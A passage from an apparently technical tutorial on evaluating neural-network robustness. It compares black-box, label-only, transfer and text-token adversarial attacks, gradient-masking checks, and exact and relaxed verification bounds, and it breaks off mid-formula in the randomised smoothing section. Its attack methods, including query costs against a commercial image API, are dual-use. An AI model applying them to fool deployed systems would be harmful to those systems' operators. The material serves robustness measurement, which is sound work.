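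Accurate estimates need many more probes. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) showed that the number of random probes needed for a given relative error grows at least in proportion to d, and that finite differences need fewer. Random directions overlap, so some queries are redundant. With d Gaussian probes, the NES estimate has a cosine of about 0.71 with the gradient, while d perpendicular probes recover the gradient completely. Berahas and colleagues concluded that random probes have no advantage in standard optimisation methods that rely on accurate gradients.

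Fooling a classifier may not require an accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took the signs of the true gradient, kept a random 20% of them and replaced the rest with random signs. A single step of ℓ∞ size 0.05 along these signs fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images. By the linear approximation, such a step achieves only about 20% of the worst-case change on average. That may be enough to change a label, but an experimenter who used the step to measure S(x, ε) would report about a fifth of the true value. Most published query counts record how many queries it took to change the label, so they are of little use for predicting how many a tight estimate of sensitivity would take.

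Ilyas and colleagues also proved that NES is close to the best possible method for someone who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They improved on it by using two regularities in the gradient. Gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so the experimenter can estimate one value for each tile. Tiles of 4 by 4 pixels reduce the large image's 150,528 unknowns to 9,408.

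"Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors" introduces an attack that keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with two queries per step. On Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for natural evolution strategies (NES). On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 703 queries and NES averaged 1,735.

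### Keeping the changes that help

Some searches never estimate a gradient. They try a random change, keep it if the objective improves, and continue from there. Suppose f is linear and each pixel value can change by at most ε. The experimenter starts by moving every pixel value up or down by ε at random, then reverses the moves one at a time, keeping each reversal that raises the output. After d + 1 queries, the perturbation is exactly the one that raises the output most. Random sampling takes many more queries because every draw replaces all the signs at once, including the ones that were already right.

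Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) built an attack called SimBA on this principle in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds a small step along it. If the correct class's probability does not fall, it subtracts the step instead, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. In the simplest set, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. Because SimBA never reuses a direction, T kept steps of size a have a combined ℓ2 length of a√T. For a linear function whose derivatives are roughly normally distributed, 1,000 kept steps on the large image would achieve about 6.5% of the worst case for that length.

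Square Attack, the random search described earlier, uses larger changes. Its ℓ∞ version starts with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and then changes squares that get smaller as the search continues. Apart from clipping at black and white, every pixel value is at one end of its permitted range. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network to test how much the shape of the changes matters. The attack averaged 73 queries when it changed squares with a uniform sign in each colour channel, and 401 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random with independent signs.

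Their explanation is that convolutional networks begin by applying small square filters to the image, and a solid square covers more complete filters than any other shape of the same area. This advantage may not carry over to systems that process their inputs differently. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, the attack needed a median of one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

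A search without gradients can give a tighter bound than one with them. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 to attack a handwritten-digit network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left 16.7% after 10,000 queries. PGD did worse because the network's gradients were a poor guide to the perturbations that cause errors.

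### Systems that return only a label

If the system returns only a label, small changes to the original image are usually uninformative because they don't change the label. Label-only searches therefore often start from a heavily altered image that already has a wrong label and move it back towards the original. Repeatedly halving the interval between a correctly labelled point and a wrongly labelled one locates a crossing of the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance in 10 queries. Moving along the boundary to a point nearer the original image is harder, because each query shows only which side a point is on.

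Guo, Gardner and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-50 and took the figures for the Boundary attack and Opt-attack from earlier work. QL-attack uses NES, and Ilyas and colleagues developed Bandits-TD.

| Attack | System returns | Average queries | Average ℓ2 size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
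| LFBA | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL-attack | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, single pixels | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, low frequencies | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The label-only attacks used more queries than any of the score-based ones and ended with larger perturbations than SimBA. They succeeded on 100% of images, but at least for the Boundary attack and LFBA this doesn't show strength, because both start from an image that is already misclassified. Google's image-labelling service then charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, SimBA would have cost an average of about $2.50 per image and the Boundary attack about $185.

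Query counts can be compared only within one experiment. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran the bandit method on ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It averaged 939 queries when it succeeded, less than a fifth of the figure in the table, and it succeeded more often.

A label-only search cannot measure S(x, ε) for the underlying score, because the experimenter never sees that score.

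### Why a small subspace can be enough

All of these attacks explore far fewer directions than the image has dimensions. For a linear function under an ℓ2 budget, the largest change achievable within a subspace, as a fraction of the worst case over all directions, equals the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in that subspace.

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) illustrates this with a linear classifier whose inputs are standard normal in every coordinate and whose boundary passes through the origin. When inputs have 150,528 coordinates, searching a random subspace of about 388 dimensions is enough to change around 68% of labels with perturbations about 5% as long as a typical input. The gradient's projection onto the subspace is only about a twentieth of the gradient's length, but most inputs are close enough to the boundary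 for the perturbations to move them across it.

A well-chosen subspace can hold much more of the gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues use the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of gradient directions. These are the directions in which gradients vary most from input to input, and each eigenvalue measures its eigenvector's share of the variation. If the first k eigenvalues add up to 0.9, their theorem guarantees that the k-dimensional subspace holds at least half the gradient's length for about 87% of inputs. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions, or 37,632 for the large image, to hold half the length. Finding the eigenvectors requires gradients, though, so an experimenter without access to the model's gradients would have to use another model's.

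The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear classifiers. If the subspace contains a fraction α of the gradient's length, an attack within it can change a linear classifier's label for every input within αε of the boundary. For a classifier with a smoothly varying gradient, Dohmatob and colleagues can guarantee this only for inputs whose estimated distance is at most αε/2, and only if ε is small enough for the gradient to stay roughly constant.

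For images, low-frequency patterns, which are smooth waves of brightness, are good search directions that can be chosen without gradients. Guo, Gardner and colleagues compared random low-frequency patterns with random single pixels on an ImageNet image. Adding or subtracting a low-frequency pattern lowered the correct class's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a single pixel.

Restricting the search to low frequencies can also exclude the perturbation the experimenter needs. In tests that aimed for a particular wrong class, low-frequency SimBA used a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the single-pixel version. But it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version succeeded on every image. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, low frequencies gave no advantage.

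### Noise in the readings

Finite differences are exact in the limit of tiny steps only if the readings are exact. Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to b, and the gradient changes by at most c per unit of distance. Berahas and colleagues show that the error in the estimated gradient is at most

√d (ch/2 + 2b/h).

The first term comes from curvature and grows with the step h, while the second comes from noise and grows as h shrinks. The bound is smallest at h = 2√(b/c), where the error is at most 2√(dcb). With c = 1 and b = one millionth, this bound is 0.004 for four inputs and 0.78 for the large image. If the large image's gradient is shorter than 0.78, the bound cannot guarantee that the estimate points even roughly in the right direction.

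Noise is a serious problem for random probes because each one has such a small effect. If each reading has random noise equal to 1% of the true sensitivity, the difference between two readings has noise of 1.4%. On the large image, that is over five times the typical effect of a random perturbation that uses the whole ℓ2 budget. The experimenter would have to repeat the pair of readings about 30 times for each probe to make the noise as small as the effect.

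A damaging perturbation is much easier to measure. If its effect is half the worst case, that effect is 35 times larger than the noise in one pair of readings. Noise therefore interferes with the search far more than with measuring its result. This is a strong reason to search on a fitted surrogate instead, as Guo, Lee and colleagues could in their work on monkey neurons.

Noise can also inflate the result. The largest of 1,000 readings of the same unaltered image is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a search that keeps the highest reading will partly select for high noise. The experimenter should remeasure the final perturbation and report only the new readings.

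### Transfer from a surrogate model

In a transfer attack, the experimenter optimises a perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then applies it to the target. However poor the surrogate is, the resulting change in the target's output is a lower bound on the target's sensitivity, but the change in the surrogate's output does not bound it.

Suppose the four-pixel system is the target and the surrogate is x₁ + x₃ + x₄. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the surrogate's worst perturbation raises each of those three pixels by 0.058. This changes the surrogate's output by 0.17 and the target's by 0.46, which is 92% of the target's true sensitivity of 0.5. A surrogate ten times as steep would give the same perturbation and the same effect on the target, but its own output would change by 1.7, more than three times the target's true sensitivity.

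The 92% is the cosine between the two gradients. For linear functions under an ℓ2 budget, the tightness ratio always equals this cosine, so even a small cosine is useful. On the large image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 5% gives a perturbation almost four times as damaging as the best of a million random draws.

Transfer attacks looked very powerful in early tests, mainly because the targets had no defences. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Three of the strongest surrogate-based attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81% to 90% of images. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against networks trained on adversarial examples. TREMBA combines surrogates with queries to the target, while LGV uses transfer alone. The surrogates for both had ordinary training.

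| Attack | What it uses from the target | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | gradients and scores | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | scores | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | labels | 4.60% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | scores | 4.06% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| LGV | nothing during the search | 2.27% | 2.92% | 1.03% |

On the robust ResNet-50, Square Attack found a little over a third of the failures that AutoAttack found, and LGV found about one in fifteen. Under LGV, ResNet-18 also appeared slightly more robust than ResNet-50, although AutoAttack showed that ResNet-18 fails more often. LGV's transfer results are valid lower bounds on each network's error, but they are so loose that the ranking partly reflects how closely each network resembles the surrogate.

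Robustly trained surrogates work better against robust targets. When Djilani and colleagues switched to them, success rates against robust targets rose by more than six percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES, an attack that uses the target's responses to adjust how much weight it gives each of several surrogates, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L, still less than half of AutoAttack's rate. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch lowered success rates by an average of 35 points. Gradient similarity helps explain these results, since the gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity with the gradients of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones.

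*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger study of nine transfer attacks on 181 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. On ImageNet, the corresponding increases were 3.67 and 8.15 points. Tests that used only undefended surrogates had therefore seriously underestimated how much transfer attacks could raise the error rates of defended models.

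The defended surrogate's robustness seemed to matter much less. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and used each as a surrogate against the others. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to assume that the most robust surrogate works best.

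An experimenter can try several surrogates, both defended and undefended, and record the largest effect on the target for each input. The perturbation that produced it can then be the starting point for a search that queries the target directly.

### Text and other discrete inputs

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An experimenter can only replace, insert or delete whole tokens, so changes to text cannot be arbitrarily small. A natural budget is a limit on the number of tokens changed.

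If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its prompt has 20, there are just under a million ways to replace one token in the prompt. Trying them all would give the exact worst-case sensitivity to one replacement, provided the output is a noiseless number such as the probability of a particular answer. With two replacements there are about 475 billion possibilities, so the experimenter needs a search that doesn't try them all.

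Gradients can help because a language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the calculations after that are differentiable. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to one token's embedding, the linear approximation predicts that replacing token a with token b changes the output by g·(v_b − v_a), where v_a and v_b are the two embeddings. One backward pass is enough to rank every possible single-token replacement by predicted effect. But the approximation may be badly wrong over the distance between two embeddings.

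Suppose an embedding is a single number v and the output is 4v(1 − v). The current token has v = 0, and the only permitted replacement has v = 1. The gradient at the current token is 4, so the linear approximation predicts that the replacement will raise the output by 4. But the output is zero for both tokens, so the true sensitivity to permitted changes in the text is zero. A continuous search over v would find a change of 1 at v = 0.5, but no token has that embedding.

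A perturbation found among continuous embeddings therefore does not give a lower bound for text. To get one, the experimenter has to convert the result into actual tokens and measure the model's output on that text. Digital images have the same problem to a lesser degree, since each pixel value has only 256 levels, and measuring the output on the rounded image solves it.

The experimenter can use the gradient to shortlist replacements, measure the effect of each and keep the best before computing a new gradient. Without gradients, they can try random replacements and keep those that increase the effect, or find a text using a surrogate model and test it on the target. Each method gives a lower bound on the worst-case effect for the chosen budget, because the final measurement is on real text.

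A budget of a few tokens does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Inserting "not" changes one token but can reverse the correct answer, so a large measured sensitivity may be correct behavior.

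## Checking how close the search came to the true maximum

A gradient attack gives a lower bound L on the sensitivity S, but it does not show how far L falls below S. A small measured effect can mean either that the system is insensitive or that the search was poor. To tell these apart, an experimenter can look for signs of a failed search, try the attack on networks small enough to solve exactly, compare it with other attacks, or try to prove an upper bound.

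### Gradient masking

An attack may search badly because the system's gradients are a poor guide. In gradient masking, damaging perturbations exist, but following the gradient does not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three causes and an adapted attack for each:

- Flat or non-differentiable components. Rounding the pixel values, for example, makes the derivative zero almost everywhere, as in Goodfellow's staircase. The attacker keeps the component in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a similar differentiable function, as Weng and colleagues did with CLEVER.
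- Randomness. If a network adds noise or transforms its input at random, a gradient from a single draw is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many draws at every step.
- Very long computations. Some defences run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradients vanish or explode. The attacker searches instead over another variable, z, and uses a differentiable function h(z) whose outputs are images that the loop would leave unchanged.

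The paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to these seven reduced the accuracy of four to 0% and of the other three to 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures are for the defences alone, without the training on adversarial examples that some designers had combined with them. The remaining two defences used only training on adversarial examples and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

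Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read voting ballots. Some were so confident in their answers that rounding turned their gradients to zero, and a modified objective solved the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes another case in defences that clean images with a diffusion model. These models remove noise over many steps, and standard code computed incorrect gradients through those steps.

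### Signs that a search has failed

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran a set of attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, some of which had masked gradients. The attacks included SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random probes. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly under ℓ∞ attacks. Each column is one network, labeled by its training method. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so small differences mean little.

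| Attack and budget | On PGD attacks of 8/255 | On FGSM attacks of 16/255 | Gradient clipping | Adversarial Interpolation | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0 | 77.0 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 17.0 | 88.5 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 73.5 | 67.5 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
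| PGD, no limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The first network behaves as a robust network should. Its accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, PGD lowers it somewhat more than FGSM, and AutoAttack lowers it only slightly more than PGD.

If a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, the longer search has probably become stuck. A large gap in the other direction is also suspicious. FGSM left the second network with 77.0% accuracy at 8/255, while PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient and found that in masked networks the loss rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell. A single large step goes past this peak, while PGD can change direction between its smaller steps.

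A larger budget cannot lower the true sensitivity, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. So an attack that does worse with a larger budget has failed at that budget. FGSM failed this way on the second network, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* found similar behaviour with APGD on one of its networks. Slow growth is harder to interpret. Doubling PGD's budget lowered the Adversarial Interpolation network's accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, but AutoAttack's result shows that PGD had found only about a third of the failures at 8/255. A single unit's response can also truly level off, as when a ReLU unit's activation reaches zero.

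With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so an attack on a classifier should always succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried PGD with 400 steps and a large budget on defences that compress images before classifying them. The attack broke every model except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to masking. The paper also argues that a model which fails at large budgets is more likely to be truly robust at small ones. Gomes's results are a reason for caution about that argument. PGD without a limit fooled the Feature Scatter network on every image, but PGD limited to 8/255 left an accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 39.0% for AutoAttack.

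An attack can also fail with no limit on perturbation size because the attack itself is faulty. Cinà and colleagues tested an implementation of the BB attack that, even without a limit, caused misclassification on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five networks. Other attacks reached 100% on the same networks. A single unit has no label to change, but an experimenter can run a similar test by checking that the attack, without a limit, raises the unit's activation at least as high as any ordinary image does.

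If random sampling or a black-box search finds a larger effect than the gradient attack on the same input, the gradient attack's bound was not tight there. The cause may be gradient masking, or it may be a poor step size or objective. The system may still be robust. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Square Attack to lower the robust accuracy of a handwritten-digit network trained with TRADES, a standard method, to 92.58%. That was lower than the best earlier white-box attack had achieved, but the network still classified most images correctly under attack.

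Outperforming random sampling is little evidence that a gradient attack came close to the true maximum, because random sampling is so weak. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) ran PGD with 100 restarts on a CIFAR-10 network, then tried 100,000 random perturbations on each image that PGD had failed to fool. None of them changed a label, and the paper presented this as evidence against gradient masking. But if the network is roughly linear, the best of 100,000 random perturbations achieves less than 9% of the worst-case change in the output. The test could then have found only errors reachable with less than about 9% of the perturbation budget, and PGD would have had to fall far short of the maximum to miss those.

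If the result keeps rising as the experimenter adds steps or restarts, the earlier runs stopped too soon, and the latest run may have too. Once the result stops rising, the search has settled, but possibly on a peak lower than the true maximum, as in the disk example.

The network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update to the network's weights, would pass most of these checks. PGD was more successful than FGSM or SPSA, improved with larger budgets, and always succeeded when the budget was unlimited. But at 8/255, the network's accuracy was still 11.5% under PGD, compared with zero under AutoAttack.

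*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports a clearer example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs, which are the ones above except for results that rise with more steps or restarts, and cautions that the list might be incomplete. Other researchers had nonetheless begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and showed none of these signs. With a budget of 4/255, one version appeared to raise a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.38%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 42.62%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

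An experimenter can also check the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope along a direction v computed from the gradient with a finite-difference slope, which is the loss at x + ηv minus the loss at x − ηv, divided by 2η. The test uses ten random directions per image and three values of η. If the system is random, both measurements should use the same random draws so noise does not hide the difference between them.

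Random directions are a poor choice for this test on large images. The gradients in *DRIFT* had a median length of 1.67, so on an image with 150,528 numbers the slope along a random direction would typically be about 0.004. The paper reports mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. If these are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes. Measuring along the computed gradient is more informative, because the slope there should equal the gradient's length. Passing this test shows that the gradient is correct at the tested points, but following a correct gradient can still lead to a local maximum below the true maximum.

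### Tests on networks with known answers

For small networks, researchers can calculate the true worst case and see how close an attack comes to it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) using Reluplex, a solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. Their network classified handwritten digits and had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They also trained a second version on adversarial examples.

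The test used ten images and tried to make each network misread every image as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases per network. In each case, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack, first searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network. Reluplex then narrowed down the true minimum to within 0.001.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On the second network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, and the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. The average improvement over the attack was 11.6% on both networks, which would correspond to a tightness ratio of about 0.9 if the networks were linear.

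The cases Reluplex did not finish may have had larger gaps. On the ordinary network, the attack's average perturbation over all 90 cases was 0.063, so Reluplex had mostly finished the cases with nearby errors.

Some individual results were much worse than the average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. The errors tended to cluster on particular images. For a 9 on the second network, the true minimums were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack had found, depending on the target digit. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the known answer fixed this, but random initial steps did not help much. An experimenter who added restarts could therefore have seen stable results and wrongly concluded that the search had succeeded.

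The attack's average error had little effect on the comparison between the two networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both, the attack gave average distances of 0.042 for the original network and 0.18 for the one trained on adversarial examples, a ratio of 4.3. The true averages were 0.039 and 0.165, a ratio of 4.2. Adversarial training therefore made the network more robust on average, although the true distance fell in seven of the 35 cases.

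*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, measured how many adversarial examples PGD misses. The table gives error rates on whole test sets. The last column excludes images that the network misclassified without an attack, since PGD had nothing to find there.

| Data | ReLU units | ℓ∞ budget | Error, no attack | Error found by PGD | True error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
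|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Digits | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Digits | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Digits | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Digits | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The four networks with 4,804 units had the same design, but each was trained for a different budget. For the CIFAR-10 network, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images, so the true error is known only as a range.

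A 43% miss rate measures how often PGD failed to find an existing error, not how far it fell short of the largest possible effect. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD from a single random start nearly always succeeded when the nearest error was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply when that error was near the edge of the budget. In those cases, only a tiny region of allowed perturbations changes the label, and few starting points lead to it. If an attack reached 95% of the worst case on every image of a linear classifier, it would find no error on images whose nearest error lay in the last 5% of the budget. A classifier with many such images would look much more robust than it was, even though the attack's tightness ratio was 0.95.

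These studies suggest that a good gradient attack often comes close to the maximum but sometimes falls far short of it. Current attacks should do better than the ones tested here. But all these networks were small, and most of those in the table were trained in ways that make proofs easier, so the tightness ratios may not apply to a large ImageNet network.

### Scores relative to the best known attack

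Nobody knows the true worst case for large networks, so researchers compare attacks with each other. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, runs many attacks on the same images and, for each image, records the smallest perturbation any of them finds that fools the network. It treats these perturbations as the results of a hypothetical best attack and judges each real attack against them.

The score uses the curve of robust accuracy against the budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area A under it. If ρ₀ is the accuracy with no attack, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and A* is the area under the best attack's curve, then the attack optimality index is

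(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. It is 1 if the attack matches the best known result on every image.

Suppose two images are both classified correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool the model are 0.2 and 1. An attack finds perturbations of 0.3 and 1. Then ε₀ = 1, A = 0.65 and A* = 0.6, so the index is 0.35/0.4, or 87.5%, even though the attack's perturbation for the first image is 50% larger than the smallest known one. If the second image had needed a perturbation of 5 instead of 1, the same result on the first image would have given an index of 97.9%. A few very robust images can therefore raise every attack's index, and an index of 98% does not mean that L is 98% of S.

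The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If the first image's true minimum were 0.1 and every attack had missed it, the score would still be 87.5%, although comparing with the true minimum would give 77.8%.

Across 102 attack implementations, the best single attack on CIFAR-10 scored 93.2% under the ℓ1 norm, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞, and none matched the pool's combined results. Small details in the code made large differences. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, one library's version of APGD, which used the DLR objective by default, scored 97%, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise researchers to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

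Scionis and colleagues applied the index to AutoAttack. The table shows results for 13 networks they had not used to design their own sets of attacks.

| Norm | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, lowest network | Their 12,000-pass set, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

AutoAttack came closest to the best known results under ℓ∞, the norm that most evaluations use. Its lowest score, 93.7%, was for an ImageNet network under ℓ2. At a budget of 3, that network's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-pass set. A high index can therefore hide a difference of several percentage points at a particular budget.

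The comparison somewhat favours the new sets, because their attacks come from the pool that defines the best known result and AutoAttack is not in that pool. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. A more serious limitation is that every attack in the pool follows gradients. If a network masks its gradients, all of the attacks may fail, yet each could still score close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such networks faithfully.

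### Upper bounds for a small network

Only an upper bound U can show how much an attack might have missed. If L is 0.2 and U is 0.25, the tightness ratio is at least 0.8. Methods for finding U differ greatly in tightness and running time.

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Let the image be (0, 0) and the ℓ∞ budget 0.1, so x₁ and x₂ can each lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The output starts at zero and is never negative, so S is the highest value it can reach. PGD finds 0.2 from most starting points. But if x₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than x₂, both ReLU units output zero and the gradient is zero. A quarter of random starts fall in this flat region, and PGD cannot leave it.

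The quickest upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' norms and the perturbation radius. For ℓ∞ perturbations, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any of its units, which is 2 for both layers here. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so U = 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4.

This is too high because it assumes that both units can reach 0.2 at the same time. The first unit reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.1, and the second only when x₂ is −0.1. Linear relaxation takes account of this conflict. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. Each unit's input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and on that range max(0, z) is at most (z + 0.2)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives

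(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2 = x₁ + 0.2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 0.1, U = 0.3.

Exact search removes the remaining error by treating each ReLU as either on or off. The network is linear in each of the four combinations, so its maximum is easy to calculate. The output is 2x₁ when both units are on, x₁ + x₂ when only the first is on, x₁ − x₂ when only the second is on, and zero when both are off. The first three are each at most 0.2, so the sensitivity is exactly 0.2 and PGD had found the true maximum.

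| Method | Result for the small network |
|---|---|
| PGD from most starting points | S is at least 0.2 |
| Exact search | S is exactly 0.2 |
| Linear relaxation | S is at most 0.3 |
| Product of layer norms | S is at most 0.4 |

The relaxation is exact if no unit can switch on or off within the budget. At the image (0.3, 0), for example, both units' inputs stay between 0.1 and 0.5. The network is then linear over the whole budget, and the relaxation gives the true sensitivity of 0.2. The product of norms is still 0.4, because it does not depend on the image.

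### Verifying larger networks

A network in which k units can switch has up to 2^k on/off combinations, so checking each one soon becomes impossible. Mixed-integer programming gives each such unit a variable that can be only 0 or 1. The solver uses relaxation to discard whole groups of combinations that cannot beat the best perturbation found so far. The difficulty depends mostly on how many units can switch, rather than on the total number of units. For a typical image, only about 1,906 of the 107,496 ReLU units in the CIFAR-10 network could switch.

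Training has a large effect on how many units can switch. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit-recognition networks, each with 4,804 units, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. In the network trained to make proofs easier, about 121 units could switch, and the solver found the exact error rate, taking 3.5 seconds per image. In the network trained on PGD attacks, about 546 could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds per image and could only narrow the error rate to between 4.21% and 7.21%.

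Relaxation alone is faster, but its bounds can be very loose on networks that were not trained for it. On small digit networks, the best ℓ∞ bound from relaxation certified less than half the true distance to the nearest error.

A loose upper bound may reflect the difficulty of the proof more than the network's sensitivity. Tjeng and colleagues took a digit network whose error under attack lay between 14.36% and 30.81%, and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The error without an attack rose by only 0.04 percentage points. The upper bound fell to 18.26%, but the lower bound rose to 15.03%. This made the network much easier to verify, but there was no evidence that it had become more robust.

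Training still makes a similar difference in 2026. Melis and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks, and the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was about three percentage points for one and about 72 for the other, which they had trained only to resist attacks. Since the gap can be that wide on small images with a small perturbation budget, an experimenter with a large ImageNet network and a larger budget should not count on certification methods for a useful upper bound.

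### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units by changing the model. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

σΦ⁻¹(p)

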